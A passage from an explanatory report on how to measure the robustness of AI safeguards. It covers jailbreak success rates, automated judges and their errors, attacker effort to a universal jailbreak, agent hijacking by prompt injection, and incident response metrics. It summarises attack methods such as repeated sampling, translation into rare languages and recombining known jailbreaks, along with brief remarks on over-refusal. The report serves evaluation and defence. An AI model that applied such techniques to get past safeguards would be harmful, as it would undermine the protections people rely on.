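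But GCG got one answer per request, whereas Generation Exploitation got 392 (eight under each of 49 settings), and a scoring program picked the most promising. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The comparison therefore doesn't show which attack is better. A fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 tries per request and count the best.

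Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment, drawing 49 answers per request under every setting. The success rate of a single answer stayed at around 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's answers are), but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above it, which made at least one success in 49 tries more likely for those requests.

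Simply repeating a request is a surprisingly strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83 per cent of them. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, had reported success rates of 88 per cent for the best method on this model and less than 60 per cent for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap is uncertain. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should first show that it succeeds more often than repeating the unaltered request.

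Changing the attack budget can also reverse a ranking. In an experiment on the small model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack based on rewriting the request succeeded 64 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for one based on nested science-fiction stories. When they gave the story attack five answers instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, the story attack succeeded 66 per cent of the time and the rewriting attack 16 per cent.

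The second condition can fail because of the prompts. Some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests asked, for example, for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering them breaks no reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's rules. Complying with one would clearly have broken the rules, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Yet the earlier study presented a success rate of over 80 per cent in this category as a failure of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to follow OpenAI's policy. Comparisons between categories have a similar weakness, because nobody has checked that the prompts about crime are as difficult as the ones about adult content.

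Companies' own reports are hard to compare for the same reasons. VentureBeat summarised what four of them had published on prompt injection by the early summer of 2026. Anthropic gave rates for Opus 4.8 on four surfaces (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing) and for several limits on the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score on one surface for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3. Success rates can vary greatly between surfaces. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent.

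A single attack success rate can also leave out prompts on which a slightly different version of the attack would work. Suppose one version works on 30 of 100 prompts, and another works on 25, including 15 on which the first failed. The best version scores 30 per cent, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 45 prompts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found this pattern in two families of attack. They warn that a company might defend against the published version and leave the other prompts exposed.

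### Errors by the judge

Human experts are slow and expensive, so most testers use software to judge whether an attack succeeded. The simplest judge searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every answer without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared this kind of judge with two others. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection.

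One attack translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu or Guarani and translates the answer back. Its success rate was 96.0 per cent when answers were judged by keywords, the highest of the eight attacks. With a classifier trained on human preferences, the rate was 62.7 per cent. With a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were, it was 2.7 per cent, the lowest of the eight.

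The researchers then read 50 of the answers, one for each request to Vicuna. In 31 of them, Vicuna had translated the request back into English without refusing or helping. The language model was not always the strictest judge, though. It put the science-fiction attack's success rate at 37.3 per cent, while the classifier put it at zero. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the individual answers, so they couldn't say how often each judge was wrong.

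In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) isolated the judge's effect more completely. They tested Garak, a popular open-source program that runs prepared attacks against a model and reports success rates. They ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using up to 100 prompts per category. They set the temperature to zero to keep the answers as constant as possible and repeated each scan three times, which gave about 23,000 pairs of prompt and answer. Garak's standard judges, mostly keyword and pattern rules, and a language model, Grok-4.1, then judged the same answers.

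The standard judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in 22 of the 25 categories. They disagreed on more than half the answers in six categories, and on 97 per cent in one, called Misleading. To find out which judgements were more reliable, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, check each answer in those 22 categories. The standard judges agreed with it 72 per cent of the time and Grok 89 per cent. The researchers calculated that, depending on the judge, a reported success rate could be off by up to 33 percentage points in either direction in the worst case, where all the disagreements push the rate the same way.

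The figures of 72 and 89 per cent measure agreement with another language model, GPT-5.2, which is not quite the same as accuracy. In the only human check, the paper's first author labelled 200 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93 per cent of them. The main finding doesn't depend on which judge was right, because changing the judge changed the attack success rate on identical answers. A more sophisticated judge isn't always better. In four of the 22 categories, the standard rules agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than Grok did, and the researchers got the best overall result by replacing 17 of the 22 judges. Replacing all 22 would have added $5.25 to the cost of a scan, which is too little to justify keeping a bad judge.

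*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used automatic judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly counted 5.8 per cent of failed attacks as successes on one set and 3.9 per cent on the other. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark, which prompts a language model for a single verdict, did much worse. On the harder set, which contained no plain refusals, more than a third of the successes it reported were false. The study is by a single independent researcher and covers only English. One of the two sets comes from the team that built JADES, although JADES performed best on the other set too.

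False successes distort the attack success rate most when real ones are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing, describes a test program that reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that simple pattern-matching judges catch about 90 per cent of real successes but also flag about 30 per cent of harmless answers. If 2 per cent of attacks really work, the success rate measured with such a judge will be about 31 per cent, and about 94 per cent of the recorded successes will be false.

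Repeated attempts make this worse, because each answer gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each request is attempted 50 times and no attack works, a judge with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would still record a successful attack on 39.5 per cent of requests. With JADES's false alarm rate of 5.8 per cent, the same formula gives about 95 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, since judges rarely mistake a plain refusal for a successful attack and tend to repeat the same errors. Even so, a judge that is accurate enough for single answers may be useless for best-of-50 tests.

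### Correcting for the judge's errors

Testers can correct a rate if they know how often the judge is wrong. They need two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and *specificity* is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. The correction comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models as judges:

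corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge behind the bank's 12 per cent has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2 per cent. At that rate, about 82 of every 1,000 attempts really succeed, and the judge correctly labels 74 of them as successes. It also wrongly labels 5 per cent of the 918 failures, or 46, as successes. This gives the 120 successes in the report, of which more than a third are false.

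A judge like this one overstates every true rate below one third and understates every rate above it, because its two kinds of error cancel out only at one third. Most companies hope for rates far below that, so imperfect judges will usually make their systems look worse than they are, unless the judge misses most of the real successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer service agents, illustrates that exception. Its judge caught only about a fifth of the known types of fault, and a rate near zero from such a judge is weak evidence about the true rate.

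The correction requires enough human-labelled answers. Suppose the bank's testers estimated the judge's sensitivity from 100 real successes and its specificity from 100 real failures. Under the method of Lee and colleagues, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true attack success rate would be roughly 2 to 13 per cent. If the testers knew the judge's error rates exactly, it would be about 6 to 11 per cent. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the small number of labelled answers, and running thousands more attacks would barely narrow the interval.

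The correction fails when there are very few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which is about recommendation systems rather than security, one estimate of specificity used three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the corrected rate is also unstable when the judge is little better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero.

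A judge's error rates can also differ from one system to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems succeed half the time, and a judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of the answers from each. The judge misses more successful attacks on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second. The measured success rates are therefore 46 per cent and 60 per cent, a gap of 14 points between equally secure systems. These figures would fit, for example, a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 for the second.

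The choice of judge can change which system appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave one attack a success rate of 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave it 64 and 36 per cent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy depends heavily on the combination of attack and model. Testers therefore need labelled answers from every system and every attack they compare, but few collect them.

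### Confidence intervals and repeated runs

Even if the judge made no mistakes, the bank's rate of 12 per cent on 1,000 requests would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. A rate of 50 per cent on 50 prompts, a common size for academic tests, would have a margin of about 14 points.

Extra attempts on the same prompts don't reduce this margin much because, like the five runs of each scenario in the Astra simulation, they are not independent tests. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 for 100 answers to each of 50 unaltered requests, but they still had only 50 requests. One way to account for this is the cluster bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws whole groups of results at random and records how much the rate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, combines it with the correction for judge error, treating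 each scientific paper as a group. Security testers could use the same method, treating each prompt as a group.

Repeated runs address a different source of uncertainty, which is that the model's answers vary from run to run, as do the prompts when a program writes them. Nguyen and colleagues ran their full experiment only once, so they don't claim that their differences are statistically significant. Setting the temperature to zero, as Erez and colleagues did, removes most of the variation, but it can also hide weaknesses that customers would encounter. On a single try, Llama 2 complied with none of the 50 unaltered requests. After 100 tries at an ordinary temperature, the strictest judge counted successes on half of them, while the figure from one researcher's informal reading was about 42 per cent.

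Two systems are easier to compare if the testers use the same prompts on both and record the result for each prompt. Suppose attackers break one system on 20 of 100 prompts and another on 30 of 100. If the two sets of prompts were different, a gap of that size could easily be luck. If they were the same, the testers can count the prompts that broke only one system. Suppose 11 broke only the second system and one broke only the first. If the systems were equally secure, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

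### Severity and wrongly refused requests

An ordinary attack success rate gives every prompt the same weight. The AdvBench requests that Nguyen and colleagues used cover both stealing from a shop and poisoning a water supply. A system that complied with ten of the less serious requests would score 20 per cent, and one that complied with two of the most serious would score 4 per cent, even though most people would consider the second system more dangerous.

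Testers can give grave requests more weight. If a grave request counts ten times as much as a petty one, the first system scores 10 points and the second 20, so the second now looks worse. With a weight of four, the second scores only 8 and looks better again. The choice of weight can therefore decide which system looks better. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting severity separately from compliance instead of combining them in one number.

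Graded judges don't solve this problem. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, gives a refusal zero. The judge rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, then adds the ratings, subtracts two and divides by eight. An answer with a 4 and a 3 scores 0.625, and Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success. The score reflects the quality of the answer, so a detailed, convincing guide to shoplifting gets full marks. A convincing answer may also be wrong, and then it would not help a criminal much.

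A system can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, as the chatbot that refuses everything does. Anthropic reported a milder trade-off in cyber-related tests of its coding tool, where its model Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more requests that it should have accepted.

Suppose a new filter cuts the bank's attack success rate from 5 to 1 per cent but raises the share of harmless requests that the assistant wrongly refuses from 0.5 to 2 per cent. If 100 of every million requests are malicious, the filter stops four more attacks and refuses about 15,000 more harmless requests. Both rates are needed to judge whether the filter is worth using. It could be worthwhile if each attack would have emptied an account, but clearly not if each would only have revealed a branch's opening hours.

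Both rates should be measured on the same version of the system with the same settings. The harmless requests should also be easy to mistake for harmful ones, because a chatbot that answers questions about cake recipes may still refuse a nurse who asks which dose of a drug is fatal. A single wrong refusal often does more harm than a correct one prevents, because an attacker can easily try again after a refusal, whereas an ordinary customer may give up.

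### Tracking one system under fixed conditions

Many security teams would say they don't need to compare their rate with anyone else's, because they run the same test before and after a change to see whether it helped. A flawed rate can still be useful for this purpose. The correction formula implies that if the judge's error rates stay the same, its mistakes shrink the measured difference between two rates but don't reverse it. For example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a true fall from 20 to 10 per cent appears as a fall from 22 to 13.5 per cent.

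In Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate of prompt injections within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. For a single attempt, it fell from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent, according to figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The improvement is more credible because the rate fell at both attempt limits. The absolute figures are less reliable, because at rates this low a few false alarms would change them considerably.

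Chouldechova and colleagues note that repeating a procedure doesn't guarantee a valid measurement. If a development team includes the test prompts in the training data, the next version will do better on the test without being any safer. The judge's errors can also change when the model does. One study they cite found that two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive refusals as compliance, but rarely made this error with other models. A team that switched to such a model would see its measured attack success rate jump even if the model were no easier to attack. Teams can guard against both problems by withholding some test prompts from the developers and labelling a fresh sample of answers by hand for each new version.

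### What a report must state

Nguyen and colleagues list the records that another researcher would need to check a rate. Together with the recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues, they imply that a report should state at least the following:

- **Attacker:** what access, skill and tools the testers assumed, and whether attackers could change the model's settings or only type into a chat window.
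- **System:** the exact version, standing instructions and temperature, and which safeguards were on.
- **Prompts:** how many there were, where they came from, how the testers chose them, and why complying with each would be harmful.
- **Attempts:** the number of tries per prompt, the rule for stopping and any help from other models, preferably with the rate at several budgets.
- **Success:** what counted as one, and whether the percentage refers to attempts or to prompts.
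- **Judge:** its version, instructions and threshold, and its sensitivity and specificity against human labels for each system and attack.
- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval and the number of complete runs.
- **Comparison figures:** the success rate of the plain, unaltered requests with the same number of tries, and the share of harmless requests that the system wrongly refused.

The bank could report most of this in a few sentences. Attackers with an ordinary account had one try at each of 1,000 requests for other customers' data, with all safeguards on. The judge counted 120 successes. Correcting this count against 200 hand-labelled answers gives a true rate of about 8 per cent (95 per cent interval: 2 to 13). The assistant also refused 2 per cent of harmless requests. A manager could tell from this that the result doesn't cover skilled attackers or attackers who try repeatedly.

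## How much effort it takes to break a safeguard

The bank's testers tried each of their 1,000 requests only once. A thief who wanted customers' data would try something else after a refusal, and he might keep going for days, learning a little from each failure. A test that leaves out adaptive attackers like him usually makes a safeguard look stronger than it is.

Evaluators can let skilled people attack the system freely and record how much effort they need to break it, in hours, money or queries. A result such as "a specialist needed seven hours" is more useful to a bank manager than "8 per cent of attacks succeeded", because she can compare seven hours with the time a thief would be willing to spend.

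### Known attacks flatter the system

Developers train their models to resist published attacks, so the models do well in tests that consist of those attacks. Good results in these tests are therefore weak evidence that a model would resist other attacks.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, shows roughly how large this effect can be. Agent hijacking is indirect prompt injection meant to make an agent do the attacker's task as well as, or instead of, its user's. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. The agents ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models of the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases.

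CAISI's staff and red-teamers from AISI then developed new attacks for this model. They worked on a random selection of the office tasks and measured success on held-back office tasks, so that an attack couldn't do well merely by being tailored to the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time against the unchanged model. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker wouldn't need to know much about the victim's set-up.

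CAISI also tested how much repeated attempts help an attacker. It chose five things an attacker might want the agent to do, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt and 80 per cent with 25. As with the attacks on Opus 4.5, repeated attempts must have helped far more in some cases than in others.

That model is long out of date. The successor to these tests is a public competition hosted by the security firm Gray Swan. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes how more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. They broke every model at least once, though some far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Testing a strong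 model with attacks that broke a weak one will therefore tend to produce a low success rate, which is a poor guide to how the strong model would cope with attacks designed for it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results from a test with known prompt injections hidden in data from connected services. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 out of 1, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000, so OpenAI can learn very little more about Sol from this test. When OpenAI tried stronger versions of these attacks, aimed at the models' use of search and other tools, Sol scored 0.910.

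OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time, or about 80 years on a single chip, on an automated search for jailbreaks. With the best one it found, an attacker could at first solve 10.0 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, despite the safeguards. After OpenAI added protections, the figure fell to zero. But this result covers only one jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about, and AISI's testers found others in every round of their own testing.

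### First breaks and universal breaks

The *time to first break* is the effort an attacker spends before a safeguard first lets through something it should have stopped. The *time to a universal break* is the effort it takes to find one method that works across many forbidden requests.

For serious misuse, the time to a universal break usually matters more than the time to a first break. OpenAI points out that a model gives meaningful help with a cyberattack only over dozens or hundreds of exchanges. If an attacker needed ten minutes to find a new trick for each exchange, a hundred exchanges would take almost 17 hours, and any of them could end in a refusal or a ban. A universal method that took seven hours to find would save time from the 43rd exchange onwards. The time to first break matters more when one success is enough, for example when a single hijacked agent could send a company's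 files to a stranger.

Evaluators define a universal jailbreak differently. For the times reported in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a jailbreak had to extract forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). OpenAI's private testers had to succeed on several examples before the company tried the method on longer tasks. A jailbreak that worked on 60 per cent of requests might pass OpenAI's first check but would fail FAR.AI's, so the time taken to find a universal jailbreak is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

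The unit used to measure effort also matters, because hours of expert time leave out the work that machines do. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's red team got one chatbot to give dangerous instructions using a program that sent it thousands of prompts. If a developer bans accounts after 50 suspicious requests, the number of queries may be a bigger obstacle than the hours. For a novice, the main obstacle may be a lack of skill, which money can only partly make up for. Testers should measure the resource that limits the attacker in their threat model, and they can report other measures too.

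### Means and medians

Suppose a team has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the bank's safeguard in each hour of work, however long it has already tried. On average it will need 1/0.05, or 20 hours. The chance that the safeguard is still unbroken after t hours is 0.95^t, which falls to one half at

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 hours.

So half of all such teams would succeed within about 13.5 hours. The mean is higher, at 20 hours, because a few teams take very long. About one in ten would succeed within two hours, and about one in ten would still be trying after 45. The bank could truthfully advertise that its safeguard takes 20 hours to break on average, but 64 per cent of teams would have broken it by then.

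The number of attackers also matters. If ten such teams work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given hour is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, and the first success comes after 2.5 hours on average. A popular chatbot has many more than ten attackers. If the first attacker to find a universal break publishes it, the fastest attacker's time matters much more than the average time.

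In practice the chance of success is unlikely to stay at 5 per cent, because it rises as a team learns how the safeguard works and falls once the team has tried its best ideas. Testers should therefore publish every team's time, or at least the share of teams that had succeeded by each hour, as well as the average.

### Teams that stop without succeeding

The average time to break a safeguard should account for teams that stop before succeeding. Suppose six teams attack a safeguard, with up to 40 hours each. Three break it, after 5, 16 and 24 hours. One has to leave for another job after 10 hours, and two use up their 40 hours without success. Statisticians call the times for the last three teams *censored*, because we know only that these teams would have needed longer.

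Six teams spent a total of 135 hours trying to break the safeguard, and three succeeded. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the right estimate of the average time needed to break it is the total time divided by the number of breaks, which is 45 hours. Averaging only the successful teams' times gives 15 hours, which makes the safeguard look too weak because it ignores the 90 hours the other teams spent without success. Treating those teams as if they had succeeded when they stopped gives 22.5 hours, which is still too low.

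The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, doesn't assume that the chance of success stays constant over time. It counts each team for as long as it took part. At hour 5, one of six teams succeeds, so the estimated chance that the safeguard survives falls to 5/6. At hour 16, one of the four remaining teams succeeds, which lowers the estimate to 5/6 × 3/4, or 62.5 per cent. At hour 24, one of three succeeds, and the estimate drops to about 42 per cent. This is the first estimate below one half, so the estimated median time to break the safeguard is 24 hours.

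The mean of 45 hours is imprecise because it is based on only three breaks. Assuming a constant chance of a break per hour, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to about 220 hours. If no team had succeeded, the testers could have given only a lower bound for the mean.

Both methods also assume that a team's chances of success don't affect when it stops. The estimate will be too low if teams give up when they are getting nowhere, and too high if the company ends the test whenever a team gets close. Testers can largely avoid both errors by fixing the number of hours in advance and sticking to it.

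### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known measurements of expert time come from UK AISI's December 2025 report. An expert red-teamer tested two leading systems released six months apart, looking in each for a universal jailbreak that would make it answer forbidden requests about biological misuse. The older system took ten minutes because the tester could find and use a publicly known weakness. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, because the tester had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

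If each figure comes from one search, some of the gap could be luck. If the two systems were equally hard to break, with a chance of success that stayed constant over time, one search would still take at least 42 times as long as the other in about 5 per cent of cases. A better explanation than luck is that a public weakness worked on the older system, while the newer one required original work. It is therefore believable that the newer system is harder to break, but the factor of 40 is very uncertain.

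AISI also warned that a model's compliance with forbidden requests may not reflect the risk. The tests did not check whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could have followed them.

The improvement was uneven. AISI found that the same model could be much easier to break outside biology, partly because developers design some monitors for only one kind of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads a red team at AISI, said that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also said that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of open-weight models can switch off the monitors and remove the refusals with little effort.

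More capable models did not resist attacks much better. AISI compared models' scores on the science benchmark GPQA with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

### Results from 2026

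None of the red-team articles that AISI had listed by 23 November 2026 appears to continue this series of expert hours, but individual results exist. For example, The Star reported in May 2026 that Davies and his team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as developing an exploit, apparently without making the model less capable. Unlike real attackers, the testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider of equal skill would probably have needed longer. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar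 ones.

The figures of seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 don't show that safeguards have stopped improving, because the earlier one is for biology and the later one is for hacking, which developers had defended less well. Attackers have also improved. Davies describes attackers and defenders as evolving together, and in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. A safeguard that withstands a better-equipped team for six hours may well be stronger than one that withstood an earlier team for seven.

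OpenAI claims that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. It bases this claim on its own offline tests and on jailbreak testing by staff and outsiders.

FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. It broke known jailbreaks into components and wrote a toolkit that automatically recombines them. It then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions and calculated how much an attacker with this toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every field tested and $24 for one that worked for cyber misuse alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or for GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the toolkit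 would cost more than $14,000.

The low prices are stronger evidence than the high ones. FAR.AI found one jailbreak for $58, so an attacker with the same tools need not spend more than that, but an unsuccessful search up to $14,000 doesn't rule out a cheaper approach. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's search, although AISI's experts had repeatedly broken the GPT-5.6 safeguards within hours. OpenAI's repairs and AISI's privileged access may explain some of the difference. But FAR.AI's toolkit also works with known techniques, so it is more like a very large fixed set of attacks than a person who adapts. FAR.AI's announcement describes its headline figures as optimistic for this reason. On some models, an expert's knowledge raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

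### Different testers and published methods

Critics could object that effort figures depend as much on the testers' skill as on the safeguard's strength. A highly skilled team might need an hour to break a safeguard that would take a less skilled team a week, so a developer could get a more impressive figure by hiring the less skilled team.

The objection is correct, but it applies to attack success rates too. Attacks on CAISI's agent succeeded 11 or 81 per cent of the time, depending on who had written them. An effort figure at least makes it obvious that the result depends on the attacker, and readers can ask who the testers were and what access they had. Comparisons are also more reliable than single figures, because when the same team attacks two systems under the same conditions, its skill affects both times. Testing with several teams of different ability can show how widely the times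 vary. A long time is weak evidence that a safeguard is strong if readers know nothing about the team, but a short time is a bad sign whoever the attackers were.

Another objection is that effort figures go out of date once a method spreads. If someone spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and posts it on a forum, the next attacker may need five minutes. The ten-minute break in AISI's tests was quick because the weakness was already public.

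Testers can meet this objection by reporting the effort of finding a method separately from the effort of using it. Anthropic does something similar in its draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. Two of the scale's four parts measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond his existing tools and how many kinds of attack it works for. The other two are *discoverability*, which is how easily he can obtain the method, and *ease of weaponization*, which is how little work and skill he needs to turn it into an attack. A method that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability, and one that is already public gets the full score. When someone publishes a jailbreak, its discoverability score rises, but its ease of weaponization can stay the same.

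Severity can also fall with time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the attacker gains nothing and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating.

An effort figure is therefore an estimate for one version of a system on one date. Testers need to repeat the measurement when a new attack method becomes public or the developer changes the safeguards. This is a real burden, and a year-old figure may be of little use to someone choosing a system now. Like attack success rates, older effort figures can still show whether safeguards were improving, if the test conditions stayed the same.

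### Mathematical guarantees

A mathematical proof of robustness wouldn't depend on the testers. Such proofs exist for some classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. The best-known method is *randomized smoothing*, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight bound in 2019.

Suppose the hospital's scan reader sorts scans into "urgent", "routine" and "unclear". Instead of classifying a scan once, the smoothed version makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

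R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. The size of the alteration is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, the attacker could change one pixel by up to 0.64 without changing the answer. In a scan of 256 by 256 pixels, they could instead change every pixel by an invisible amount, up to 0.0025.

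The proof works because altering the scan only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and most of the shifted cloud overlaps with the original one. After a shift of length d, the most common answer's probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and the runner-up's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). In the example, both limits reach 50 per cent when d is 0.64, so the original answer stays ahead for any smaller shift, however the attacker chooses the alteration.

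Doubling the noise would double R if the probabilities stayed the same, but noisier scans are harder to classify. If σ rose to 1 and the probabilities moved to 0.7 and 0.3, R would fall to about 0.52. The hospital can only estimate pA and pB from a finite number of noisy copies, so in practice the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. It also covers only whether the answer is stable, so if the classifier wrongly calls a haemorrhage routine, a small alteration won't change that answer.

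A chatbot is a much harder case. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, such as 0.0025, but words can't. More importantly, the size of a change to a text doesn't correspond to the size of the change in its meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse it, while a translation changes every word and leaves the request the same. The output is also a problem, because a chatbot can write an unlimited number of different answers, and whether one of them is harmful may depend on what it wrote five messages earlier.

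Researchers have proved narrower bounds for text classifiers, for example against an attacker who can replace only a few words. Such a bound could be useful for a spam filter, since spammers want to keep most of their message. Someone trying to get weapons advice from a chatbot has no original text to preserve and can write a completely new request after every refusal.

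## Detection, containment and recovery after a failure

Determined attackers eventually get past most safeguards, and AI agents sometimes get past them without an attacker. The damage then depends on how quickly somebody notices the failure, stops it and gets the system working again. Attack success rates and measures of attacker effort leave out this part of resilience, but evaluators can measure it in exercises before release and from records of real incidents.

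### Four measurements

Suppose a customer of the bank discovers at noon on a Saturday how to make the help assistant reveal other people's account details.

- *Time to detect* runs from the start of the failure until someone who can act on it knows about it. If the fraud team notices at noon on Sunday, it is 24 hours.
- *Time to contain* runs from detection until the harm stops growing. If engineers take the assistant offline at 2 pm on Sunday, it is two hours.
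- *Time to recover* runs from containment until the system is doing its normal work safely. If the assistant returns with a better filter at 2 pm on Monday, it is another 24 hours.
- *Extent of harm* is the damage the failure does in the meantime, such as 300 customers' details in a stranger's hands.

The results depend on when each measurement starts and stops. If a monitoring program raised an alert at five past twelve on Saturday and nobody read it until Sunday, a company that counts the alert as detection could report a time to detect of five minutes. Some organisations measure recovery from the start of the failure, which would give 50 hours here instead of 24. If the company publishes the time of each event, readers can calculate whichever interval they need.

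### The resilience curve

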